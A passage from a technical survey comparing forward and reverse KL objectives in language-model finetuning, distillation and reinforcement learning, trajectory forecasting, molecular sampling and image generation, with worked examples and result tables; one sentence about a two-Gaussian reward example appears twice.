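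Whether sharpening helps depends on how good the model already is. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared such losses on 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that favour probable tokens, including −q, consistently beat maximum likelihood when the model was strong in the subject. Maximum likelihood did better when the model was weak, and no loss was best in between. This makes sense, because a model must usually be right for its confidence to be a useful guide to which training tokens to trust.

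A token weight determines how strongly to imitate the observed token but, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify where the rest of the probability should go. Reverse KL would settle this by comparing every alternative with the target distribution, but a dataset lacks the information needed for that comparison.

Verine and colleagues measured how such weights affect variety. They finetuned OLMo-1B on stories and estimated precision (the share of generated texts that resemble human ones) and recall (the share of human texts that resemble generated ones). Maximum likelihood gave 81.4% precision and 8.9% recall. Weighting tokens by the square root of q, their version of an earlier method called GOLD, raised precision to 99.3% but cut recall to 0.2%. TaiLr with γ = 0.00001 changed little, giving 83.9% precision and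 9.3% recall.

Verine and colleagues recommend weighting in the opposite direction, so that improbable tokens count for more. Their general weight is q^(1−α), and a model that can represent any distribution then learns one proportional to p^(1/α), which is the target at temperature α. Weighting by the square root of q corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. With α = 1.4, recall rose to 11.9% while precision fell to 54.2%. Another of their losses, which ignores tokens that the model already gives enough probability, reached a recall of 12.6% with precision almost unchanged at 81.3%. They argue for training for coverage first and lowering the temperature afterwards, since raising the temperature of a narrow model mostly adds errors. They caution that their losses can be less stable in training than maximum likelihood.

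## Combined objectives in trajectory forecasting, molecular simulation and image generation

The token weights used for text never look at what the model itself writes. Methods for forecasting vehicle paths, sampling molecules and generating images do train on the model's own samples. To get a reverse term, they need something they can evaluate in place of the target density p. If the substitute is a density p̃, reverse KL changes as follows:

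$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\tilde p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}\right].$$

If p̃ is a thousand times too low in some region, the penalty on each sample there is 6.9 nats too large, and training may remove a real mode. An overestimate of the same size makes the penalty 6.9 nats too small, and the model can go on making errors there.

### A cost map for vehicle paths

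Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, forecast where a car will drive next, given its recent path and an overhead map made from laser scans and camera images. They wanted forecasts that include every plausible route but rarely hit an obstacle, so they minimised a symmetrised cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) + \beta\,H(q,\tilde p).$$

Like MIXCE for text, this objective has no entropy term, so only its forward half keeps the model from always predicting the safest path.

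The forward half needs the exact density of a path that somebody drove, and the reverse half needs gradients through sampled paths. The model provides both by building a path one position at a time:

$$x_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_t.$$

Here z_t is Gaussian noise, and a network computes μ_t and σ_t from the map and the earlier positions. Each path corresponds to exactly one sequence of noise values. In one dimension, if μ is 10 metres and σ is 0.5 metres, a noise value of 1.2 gives a position of 10.6 metres. Conversely, an observed position of 10.6 metres gives a noise value of 1.2. Dividing the Gaussian density at 1.2 by σ gives the model's density at that position, 0.39 per metre.

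Rhinehart and colleagues defined p̃ with a small network, which they trained to predict which grid cells the car would occupy and then kept fixed. It acts as a cost map that penalizes obstacles more than open road. A path's probability under p̃ is the product of the probabilities of its positions, so their order doesn't matter. A path that jumped between lanes at every step could be as probable as a smooth one, so the model has to learn to drive smoothly from the forward term.

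They kept p̃ simple to avoid severe underestimates caused by too little data. We can work out what such an underestimate would do. Suppose 20% of cars turn left at a junction, the rest go straight, and the model can represent any split. The best model then sends this share of cars left:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p̃ is correct | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| p̃ gives left turns a probability of 1 in 10,000 | 11.0% | 2.0% |

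Even with a correct p̃, the model forecasts left turns too rarely because the entropy term is missing. An incorrect p̃ makes this worse, but when β is small, the forward term keeps left turns in the forecast.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the loss on about 1,200 held-out examples of driving in northern California. The table gives results for their strongest model, including a version that uses a squared distance instead of the cost map. The cross-entropies are in nats, and the forward one can be negative because densities can exceed one. The distances are squared and compare 12 sampled paths with the path the car took.

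| | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Best of 12 | Average of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reverse term | −70.2 | 125.0 | 1.53 | 11.3 |
| Cost map, β = 0.1 | −66.9 | 119.0 | 1.86 | 10.7 |
| Squared distance | −65.1 | 124.8 | 1.66 | 8.5 |

The cost map improved the reverse cross-entropy by 6 nats and worsened the forward one by 3.3. A simpler model had a better trade-off, improving the reverse cross-entropy by 9.7 nats and worsening the forward one by 0.7. These improvements are partly to be expected, because the reverse cross-entropy on the test set uses the same cost map as training. In the example pictures, which are more independent evidence, some forecasts ran into obvious obstacles without the reverse term, and many avoided them when it was included.

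### Squared distance as a substitute

The squared-distance version comes from letting p̃ be a Gaussian centred on the one path the car took. This is easy to compute but wrong whenever more than one future was possible. At a fork where half the cars go left and half go right, the path with the lowest penalty on average is midway between the two routes and runs into the divider. The term meant to improve sample quality therefore reintroduces the averaging that blurs images.

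In *Generative Hybrid Representations for Activity Forecasting with No-Regret Learning*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used this substitute to predict, from two seconds of first-person kitchen video, where the person will move and what they will do over the next five seconds. For actions, p̃ gives a higher probability to times close to when the action happened.

With separate models for movement and actions, adding the reverse terms cut the average squared distance from 1.55 to 0.92 but worsened the forward cross-entropy for movement by 12 nats. In a joint model, the distance fell from 1.45 to 0.97 with almost no change in forward cross-entropy, and the precision of the predicted actions rose from 42.9% to 44.1%. The joint model showed little sign of lost coverage, since the distance of its best sample barely changed.

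But a lower average distance is weak evidence that the paths are more realistic, because the reverse term penalises that distance directly. A regression model that always predicts a single path scored 0.39, better than every generative model in the comparison. Guan and colleagues describe the reverse term as regularisation, which fits these results better than calling it a measure of realism.

Other work has changed how forecasts are sampled. If 2% of drivers make an unusual turn, 12 independent samples from a perfect model will miss it 78% of the time. Yuan and Kitani (2019), in *Diverse Trajectory Forecasting with Determinantal Point Processes*, therefore kept a trained variational autoencoder and added a network that chooses a set of latent codes at once, using a loss that favours dissimilar paths. *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, a 2020 paper, likewise presents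 a sampler that can be added to an existing forecaster. Such a set can include the rare turn, but a planner can't infer from it how likely the turn is.

Many recent forecasting models use diffusion, which can represent several distinct futures without averaging them. This removes one reason for adding a reverse KL term, although a flexible model can still generate a few paths that pass through obstacles.

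### Known energies and Boltzmann generators

Molecular simulation needs no substitute density, because the energy function gives the Boltzmann distribution up to the constant Z. Noé and colleagues introduced Boltzmann generators in 2019 to sample from such targets. A Boltzmann generator is a normalizing flow whose samples are molecular configurations, and its training can combine two terms:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log q(x)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[E(x) + \log q(x)].$$

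The likelihood term trains the network on example configurations from ordinary simulations, so the network learns where the molecule's stable states are. The energy term can't provide this information for a state the network never produces. It equals the reverse KL minus log Z, and it penalises configurations with overlapping atoms or strained bonds. Its log q part keeps the network from producing only the lowest-energy shape.

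In molecular simulation, the weak point is usually the training examples. Molecules can take so long to move between stable states that researchers start separate simulations in each, and the number of examples per state then reflects how long each simulation ran. Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in one state and 10% in another, but the dataset has equal numbers of both. If the forward and reverse KL terms have equal weights and the model can match the distribution within each state exactly, the combined objective is lowest when the model puts about 27% of its probability in the rarer state.

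Reweighting can correct this after training. Each sample gets a weight proportional to exp(−E(x))/q(x), and weighted averages replace plain ones. In the example, this restores the 90:10 split exactly in the limit of many samples, and 100 weighted samples are about as informative as 87 drawn directly from the target. Reweighting corrects towards the distribution defined by the energy function, so any error in that function remains.

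Reweighting can't recover a state that the model never samples. If the model gives the rarer state a probability of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 samples will include none from that state, and the weighted average will then put its share at zero. The weights look normal in this case, as they did for Xu's collapsed samplers. If one sample does land in the rarer state, it carries about 92% of the total weight.

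Recent work on samplers has focused on finding the missing states. Annealing and the reverse diffusive KL of He and colleagues both do this without example configurations, but samples from the second method can't be reweighted. A combined loss still makes sense when examples of every important state are available and unbiased averages matter.

### Adding a discriminator to maximum likelihood

Photographs come with neither an energy function nor a simple density, but a discriminator can estimate log(p/q) from samples. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, used one to train a normalizing flow, whose exact likelihood they could also compute. The flow minimises

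$$V(q, D) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)],$$

where V is the adversarial loss, which the discriminator D maximises. At λ = 0 the training is purely adversarial, and a very large λ gives maximum likelihood. Their V estimates the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other), so the combination isn't literally a sum of two KLs.

The table shows the negative log-likelihood of test images (lower is better) and a classifier-based score for sample quality (higher is better).

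| Training | Digits: quality | Digits: nats per image | CIFAR-10: quality | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | −3,335 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 9.24 | −1,604 | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Combined | 9.37 | −3,343 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

Over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the adversarial model's log-likelihood is about 10,600 nats worse than the maximum likelihood model's. The combined loss gave a compromise between likelihood and sample quality on photographs. On digits it seemed to do best on both, but those two scores come from different points in training. When its sample quality was best, the combined model scored −3,122 nats (lower is better), slightly worse than the maximum likelihood model's −3,288 at its own best point. The adversarial model scored +26,350.

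This did not show in the adversarial loss, which levelled off early while the likelihood of both training and test images kept getting worse. Grover and colleagues traced the problem to the generator, which mapped its noise into an extremely small volume of image space. Adding the likelihood term largely reversed this.

They interpret the squeezing as mode collapse, but it doesn't show that whole kinds of digit were missing. A generator whose images lie on a very thin surface can have a very low likelihood even if that surface passes close to every real image. The quality scores aren't conclusive either, because a mixture of narrow Gaussians centred on the training images beat the adversarial model on both quality and likelihood, although it does little more than memorise those images.

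Fisher, Smith and Walsh (2018), in *Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines*, tracked forward and reverse KL while training restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that define an energy for each image. On handwritten digits, maximum likelihood lowered forward KL while reverse KL rose. After 25 epochs they added an adversarial term with 90% of the weight, and reverse KL fell quickly towards zero.

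This is expected if a reverse term corrects the excesses of maximum likelihood, but the measurement probably makes the method look better than it is. Fisher and colleagues estimated both divergences from nearest-neighbour distances, and their critic also scored samples by their nearest neighbours, though in the network's hidden layer. They prove that with a perfect discriminator, the average of −log D over generated samples is never below reverse KL. This bound can fail with an imperfect discriminator, because a model that fools it gets a low loss however large the reverse KL is. The experiments used a different critic function, which worked better in practice.

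### When the two terms conflict

In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to minimize the average of log((1 − D)/D) over its samples. With a perfect discriminator D, this average equals the reverse KL, so adding it to the maximum-likelihood loss amounts to minimizing the unweighted sum of forward and reverse KL.

They found that a common kind of model can't satisfy both terms. A variational autoencoder usually adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel. Maximum likelihood increases this noise to account for details the model can't predict, while the adversarial term pushes it towards zero because the discriminator easily spots noisy images. Lucas and colleagues inserted a small invertible network between the decoder and the image, so that Gaussian noise in the decoder's output becomes structured variation in the pixels.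 On CIFAR-10 they compared:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAN | about 7.0 | 31.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 4.4 | 171.0 |
| Same, with invertible network | 3.5 | 112.0 |
| Combined loss, Gaussian output | 4.4 | 58.6 |
| Combined loss, with invertible network | 3.9 | 28.0 |

With the invertible network, the adversarial term worsened likelihood by 0.4 bits per dimension but cut FID by three quarters. Without the network, the model trained with the same term produced much worse images than the GAN. The output distribution therefore mattered about as much as the choice of loss. The adversarial term also matches reverse KL less closely than the formula suggests, because the discriminator receives the decoder's means without noise, while the likelihood term includes the noise.

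Better architectures later did more for image quality than this kind of combination. The best FID that Lucas and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 was 17.2. EDM, a diffusion model from 2022 trained without a discriminator, reached 1.97. (Lucas and colleagues scored against held-out images, which makes the comparison inexact but can't plausibly explain so large a gap.)

### Direct Discriminative Optimization

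Adversarial terms have since returned as a way to finetune models that are already good. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, build the discriminator out of the generative model itself. They freeze a copy of the pretrained model as a reference, q_ref, and define

$$D(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x)+q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

Training adjusts q so that D separates real images from images the reference generated. A perfect discriminator is p/(p + q_ref), so a model that can represent any distribution does best with q = p. The method needs no second network and avoids backpropagating through sampling, which would take too much computation for a model that samples in dozens of steps.

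Zheng and colleagues say the method exploits reverse KL, but its basic loss behaves like forward KL in extreme cases. The loss is infinite if q drops a mode that the reference covers, while stray samples add only a limited amount. If q puts probability where neither the data nor the reference has any, there are no training images there with which to correct it. The method therefore works in rounds, and the best model from each round becomes the next reference.

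Zheng and colleagues prove that a loss close to its minimum limits both forward and reverse KL, provided certain density ratios are bounded. The forward KL bound requires the reference model to cover the data, which maximum likelihood encourages. The reverse KL bound also requires that the reference density never greatly exceed the data density. This is hard to meet because the method is meant to correct models that put too much probability where the data have little.

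The practical version departs further from the theory. Image log-likelihoods run into the thousands, so Zheng and colleagues multiply log(q/q_ref) by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With a suitable weight on the generated images, the optimum becomes

$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{1/\beta}\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1-1/\beta}.$$

This overshoots the target, as guidance does. If the target is a Gaussian with variance 1 and the reference has variance 1.5, the optimum has variance 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 0.25 at β = 0.1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't converge to the data distribution, and they keep the best-performing model from each round. For diffusion models, they also replace the log ratio with a difference in denoising error at one random noise level.

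The FID scores, all without guidance, improved substantially:

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDM | CIFAR-10, by class | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L | ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.74 | 1.79 |

Each round took less than 1% of the original training, though the best diffusion results needed dozens of rounds. On CIFAR-10, continuing to train with the original diffusion loss brought no improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain there.

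Escaping forward KL is a less certain explanation for the improvement. At the start of a round, q equals q_ref, so D is ½ everywhere. The expected gradient of the exact loss then points in the same direction as the maximum likelihood gradient, and would be zero for a model that had fully converged under maximum likelihood. The improvement must come from later steps, from the approximations, or from the pretrained models not having fully converged. In any of these cases, generated images might help by exposing errors that real images don't.

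The results also provide little evidence about coverage. FID mixes quality with variety, the only other score is the Inception Score on one dataset, and neither shows whether likelihood got worse. Autoguidance, which corrects samples during generation, had already reached almost the same FID, 1.01 with EDM2-S on the 64 × 64 images. Direct Discriminative Optimization moves the extra computation from sampling to training, which reduces total computation if people use the model heavily.

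Zheng and colleagues report that the two approaches can be combined, and that autoguidance lowers the finetuned EDM2-L's score from 1.26 to 1.21. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses the objective for diffusion language models that generate text in a few steps, where the model's own likelihood ratio again replaces a separate discriminator.

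## Distillation and reinforcement learning of language models

In distillation, the target p is the teacher's distribution. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token in any context, so researchers don't need a substitute density. They can compute forward and reverse KL equally easily and choose between them based on their effects.

### Two arguments for reverse KL

The older practice was to have the teacher write texts and train the student on them with forward KL. MiniLLM, which Gu, Dong and colleagues presented in 2024, uses reverse KL on texts the student writes. They reasoned that a student too small to match its teacher should lose some of the teacher's variety rather than write things the teacher almost never would. Reverse KL encourages this because it penalises texts that are improbable under the teacher more heavily than it penalises missing modes.

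The other argument concerns the contexts the student is trained on. A student trained only on the teacher's texts never learns how to continue after its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. Reverse KL between whole texts is an average over the student's texts, so a method derived from it both uses the reverse direction and trains the student on its own texts, which is called on-policy training.

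GKD, a distillation method from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), separates the choice of divergence from the choice of training text. As Kim and Baek describe it, GKD compares the teacher and student token by token on text generated by either model, using the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence has a tunable weight λ, and it behaves like forward KL when λ is near 0 and like reverse KL when λ is near 1.

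### Twelve runs with three teachers

Training a student with reverse KL on its own texts can make its outputs less varied, and either the divergence or the source of the texts might be responsible. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each teacher, they trained four students, one for each combination of forward or reverse KL with texts from the teacher or the student. Each run lasted 800 steps, with 32 problems per step, and they computed the divergence over the full vocabulary.

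Forward KL raised the average entropy of the students' next-token distributions as they solved problems from MATH500, a standard math test, and reverse KL lowered it. This held for every teacher and both sources of training text. Training on the student's own texts gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the KL direction. So the low entropy of on-policy distillation comes mainly from reverse KL, and training on the student's own texts partly offsets it.

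The agreement across teachers is weaker evidence than it looks. All three teachers were distilled from the same larger models and have nearly the same entropy, and each combination was run with only one random seed. Token entropy is also an indirect measure of variety, since a student can vary its wording while always solving problems the same way.

Accuracy depended on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1, students trained with reverse KL did slightly better than the untrained student, and those trained with forward KL did worse, especially on-policy. At a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, all twelve trained students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the untrained student's 42.9%. Much of forward KL's apparent disadvantage probably came from extra randomness, which gives a long solution more chances to go wrong. Lowering the temperature removes that randomness.

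### When the student is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that gets extra information, such as a correct solution to the same problem. The student learns to answer as the teacher does, but without seeing that information. This method needs no stronger model, but the extra information makes the teacher's answers less varied, and each improvement in the student also changes the teacher.

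A small shift in the teacher can compound over rounds of distillation. Suppose the student chooses between two good methods 60:40, and its teacher is a copy of it whose split shifts to 70:30 when it sees a solution. If the copy stays frozen, a student that matches it exactly ends at 70:30. If the copy is renewed from the student after each round, and seeing a solution always multiplies the odds by the same factor, the split after ten rounds is about 99:1. The student matches its teacher exactly in every round, so this narrowing would occur under either direction of KL.

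Reverse KL worsens the loss of entropy when the student matches the teacher imperfectly. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the model's entropy collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed with an even mixture of the two directions (λ = 0.5) when the teacher was always the current student. Using a moving average of past students as the teacher prevented this, even when the current student made up 5% of the average at every step.

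To save computation, the method compared the models on only the student's 100 most probable tokens and grouped the rest into one "tail". Using fewer tokens with this tail also raised entropy, but leaving out the tail and rescaling the remaining probabilities kept entropy roughly constant regardless of the number of tokens used.

When Qwen3-0.6B was trained for 500 steps on the GSM8K mathematics problems, forward KL was the only one of five settings of λ that left the model with more entropy than it had at the start. In shorter runs, reverse KL reduced accuracy below that of the untrained model at a learning rate where settings closer to forward KL still improved it. As long as entropy did not collapse, though, the choice of settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

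### The target hidden in a reward

Reinforcement learning has no teacher. The model writes answers, a reward r(x) scores each answer x, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To keep the model from drifting too far, training usually also penalises its reverse KL from a reference model q_ref, normally a copy from before this phase. With a penalty of weight b, the objective to maximise is

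$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This looks different from imitation, but it defines a target too. Let

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Then log p(x) is log q_ref(x) + r(x)/b − log Z, and substituting this into reverse KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] + \log Z.$$

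Multiplying by −b and rearranging gives J(q) = b log Z − b KL(q‖p). Since Z does not depend on q, maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to p. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, credits this result to Korbak and colleagues and notes that it holds for any model family, even one that can't represent p.

The target's shape follows from the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

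$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = \frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/b}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in the ratio of their target probabilities is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio. If the reference model makes the first answer nine times as likely as the second, the target does too, and weakening the penalty by lowering b doesn't change this.

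If the rewards differ by 0.1 and b is 0.01, the exponential is e¹⁰, so the odds of the better answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. The table shows the target when the reference model gives the worse answer nine times the probability of the better one.

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Better answer's share of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
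| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At b = 0.01, a model that matches its target perfectly almost never gives the second answer, even though that answer's reward is nearly as high as the first's. The target itself has only one mode at this setting, so reverse KL has not dropped any.

The formula also shows that a reward can be chosen to produce variety. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two Gaussian modes. The reward is positive where the reference model assigns less probability than the desired mixture and negative where it assigns more, and the target is then exactly that mixture.

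works through such a case with two Gaussian modes. The reward is positive wherever the reference model gives too little probability and negative wherever it gives too much, and the target is then exactly the desired mixture.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. That probability can be negligible. With a reward gap of 0.1 and b = 0.001, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ for the worse answer in our example.

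### Reverse KL with right-or-wrong rewards

The target is a less convincing explanation for lost variety when every correct answer earns the same reward. As b shrinks, the target then approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The filtered model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, yet models trained with this kind of reward often lose variety. A common sign is that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, falls while accuracy on a single attempt rises.

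Dymetman attributes collapse to reverse KL combined with misspecification. A language model can easily learn to always give the same correct answer, but it may be unable to reproduce the proportions of all correct answers. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct, and one particular answer makes up a fifth of the correct ones. A model that gives only that answer has a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats. A model that keeps every correct answer in proportion but is sometimes wrong has the same reverse KL at an error rate of about 21% if b = 0.1, and at only 1.7% if b = 0.01. When b is small, a varied model must therefore be almost free of errors to have a lower reverse KL than a collapsed one.

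He demonstrates this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. The trained model generates each token from only the previous one, so it can't use the first token directly when generating the third. Because the problem is so small, he could compute every gradient exactly.

| Penalty weight b | Entropy (nats) | Where the probability goes |
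| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on (0, 0, 0), the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 97% on the three sequences that repeat one token |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on (0, 0, 0) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on (0, 0, 0) |

The target, which is the filtered model, has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, so it did not cause the loss of variety. Fitting the same limited model to this target by forward KL preserves far more variety, but the result is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the reference model's 35%. The collapsed model is almost always correct, so someone who needs one right answer would prefer it.

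The experiment also suggests that collapse can have a cause other than misspecification. When Dymetman let the model condition on both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, it still collapsed at small b if training started from the reference model. Starting from a solution found with a larger b greatly reduced the collapse. Early in training, the strong pressure to be correct apparently pushes the model towards a single answer before it has learned the others.

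Forward KL can use the filtered model itself as its target, but reverse KL can't, because a softmax gives every wrong answer some probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Dymetman points to work by Kruszewski, in which he and other colleagues trained models towards the filtered model using divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL. Those closer to forward KL gave more variety and less precision.

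### Matching a distribution within a group

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL. They start from GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They show that because GRPO has no entropy bonus, its implied target is a point mass on the highest-scoring answer. This argument supports at least as well the conclusion that the direction of the KL is not to blame, since forward KL to a point mass also has a single answer as its optimum. Changing the direction alone would therefore not restore diversity.

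DMPO changes the target. Within each group, it gives every answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's score and α is a temperature. With α = 0.5 and four answers scoring 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the shares are 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%. The two best answers get equal shares even if the reference model strongly prefers one of them. DMPO's loss is the GRPO loss plus the squared difference between these target shares and the model's own shares of the group.

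Li and colleagues present the squared error in DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, but swapping the two distributions leaves squared error unchanged. They chose it because it stays finite when the model neglects an answer completely, whereas the gradient of forward KL can become enormous. Since the groups come from the model's own samples, DMPO can preserve an answer that the model still gives but can't recover one that it has stopped giving.

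DMPO also approximates the model's shares, computing them from the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short answers. If two 100-token answers have shares in the ratio 2:1, the model's probabilities for the complete answers differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. So a perfect match within the group doesn't make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), contrary to one of the paper's propositions.

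DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. On text versions, it scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%. Finding better solutions is consistent with broader exploration, but solution quality measures variety only indirectly.

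*TMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion models, minimising forward KL to a target that favours high-reward sampling paths. It uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the error in each path's probability, so a forward KL of 0.02 nats guarantees an error of at most 0.1. The same bound holds for reverse KL, although the paper presents it as something reverse KL can't provide. Unlike reverse KL, forward KL also prevents the model from giving any of the paths zero probability.

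A third proposal also turns out to be a forward KL method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome. If training treats this scaled reward as a constant, the gradient is

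$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{r(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla\log q(x)\right] = \sum_x r(x)\,\nabla\log q(x),$$

which is the maximum likelihood gradient for a target proportional to the reward. Equally good outcomes therefore end up equally probable.

### Changing the reward instead of the divergence

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against blaming reverse KL for mode collapse. They argue that a flexible model can match its target under either direction of KL, so the first thing to check is whether the target is varied. They find that it often isn't with the small penalty weights and equal rewards common in practice. They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so a target that splits probability 9 to 1 between two equally good answers does not qualify.

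Their remedy, called MARA, keeps the usual objective and adjusts the reward. It picks a good answer z to which the reference model gives high probability, then gives every other good answer x the reward

$$r(z) + b\,\bigl(\log q_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\bigr).$$

In the 9 to 1 example with b = 0.01, this adds only 0.022 to the rarer answer's reward, and the target becomes an even split. Among good answers, the differences in the reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving an entropy bonus that favours spreading probability across them.

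In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the untrained model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the format. A better target therefore helps, but the ordinary objective's target doesn't fully explain the collapse. That target preserves the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it explains why runs usually settled on 1, but not why they stopped producing the other number, unless the untrained model hardly ever produced it.

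The gains were smaller on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward and scored it on separate questions with a different reward model. They also counted how many functionally distinct answers the trained model gave to a question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Training | Reward on new questions | Distinct answers | Difference in meaning |
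| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the last row differs clearly from the others. Ordinary training had barely reduced this number, and no method restored the differences in meaning between answers. In a drug design task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (for example, 6,834 against 6,569), but they did not cover a broader range of structures.

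### Penalties in the forward direction

The last row of the table used a penalty of b KL(q_ref‖q), which sounds like a switch to forward KL training. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that it isn't. The gradient of this objective is not the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target, and its optimum is

$$q(x) = \frac{b\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)},$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards still preserve a 9 to 1 preference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise derives separate optimal policies for the two penalties.

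The direction of the penalty still matters when rewards differ. In the earlier example, the reward gap is 0.1 and the reference model gives the worse answer 90% of the probability. At b = 0.01, that answer keeps 8.9% under the forward penalty and 0.04% under the reverse one. At b = 0.001, it keeps 0.9% under the forward penalty and almost none under the reverse one. Both penalties concentrate the optimum on the better answer as b falls, but the worse answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to b under the forward penalty and exponentially in 1/b under the reverse one. The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that the regulariser affects both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimises.

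Experiments disagree about which penalty works better, partly because they compare the model with different things:

| Work | Compared with | Better direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Unifying Stable Optimization* | the model that wrote the current samples | reverse |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | the reference model | reverse |
| *Low-probability Tokens* | an adjusted copy of the current model | forward |

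In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL made learning steadier but led to lower final performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful on mathematics problems. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) penalised the model for discarding tokens that were plausible under an adjusted copy of its own distribution. The copy was only a rough guide, and reverse KL made the model follow it too closely.

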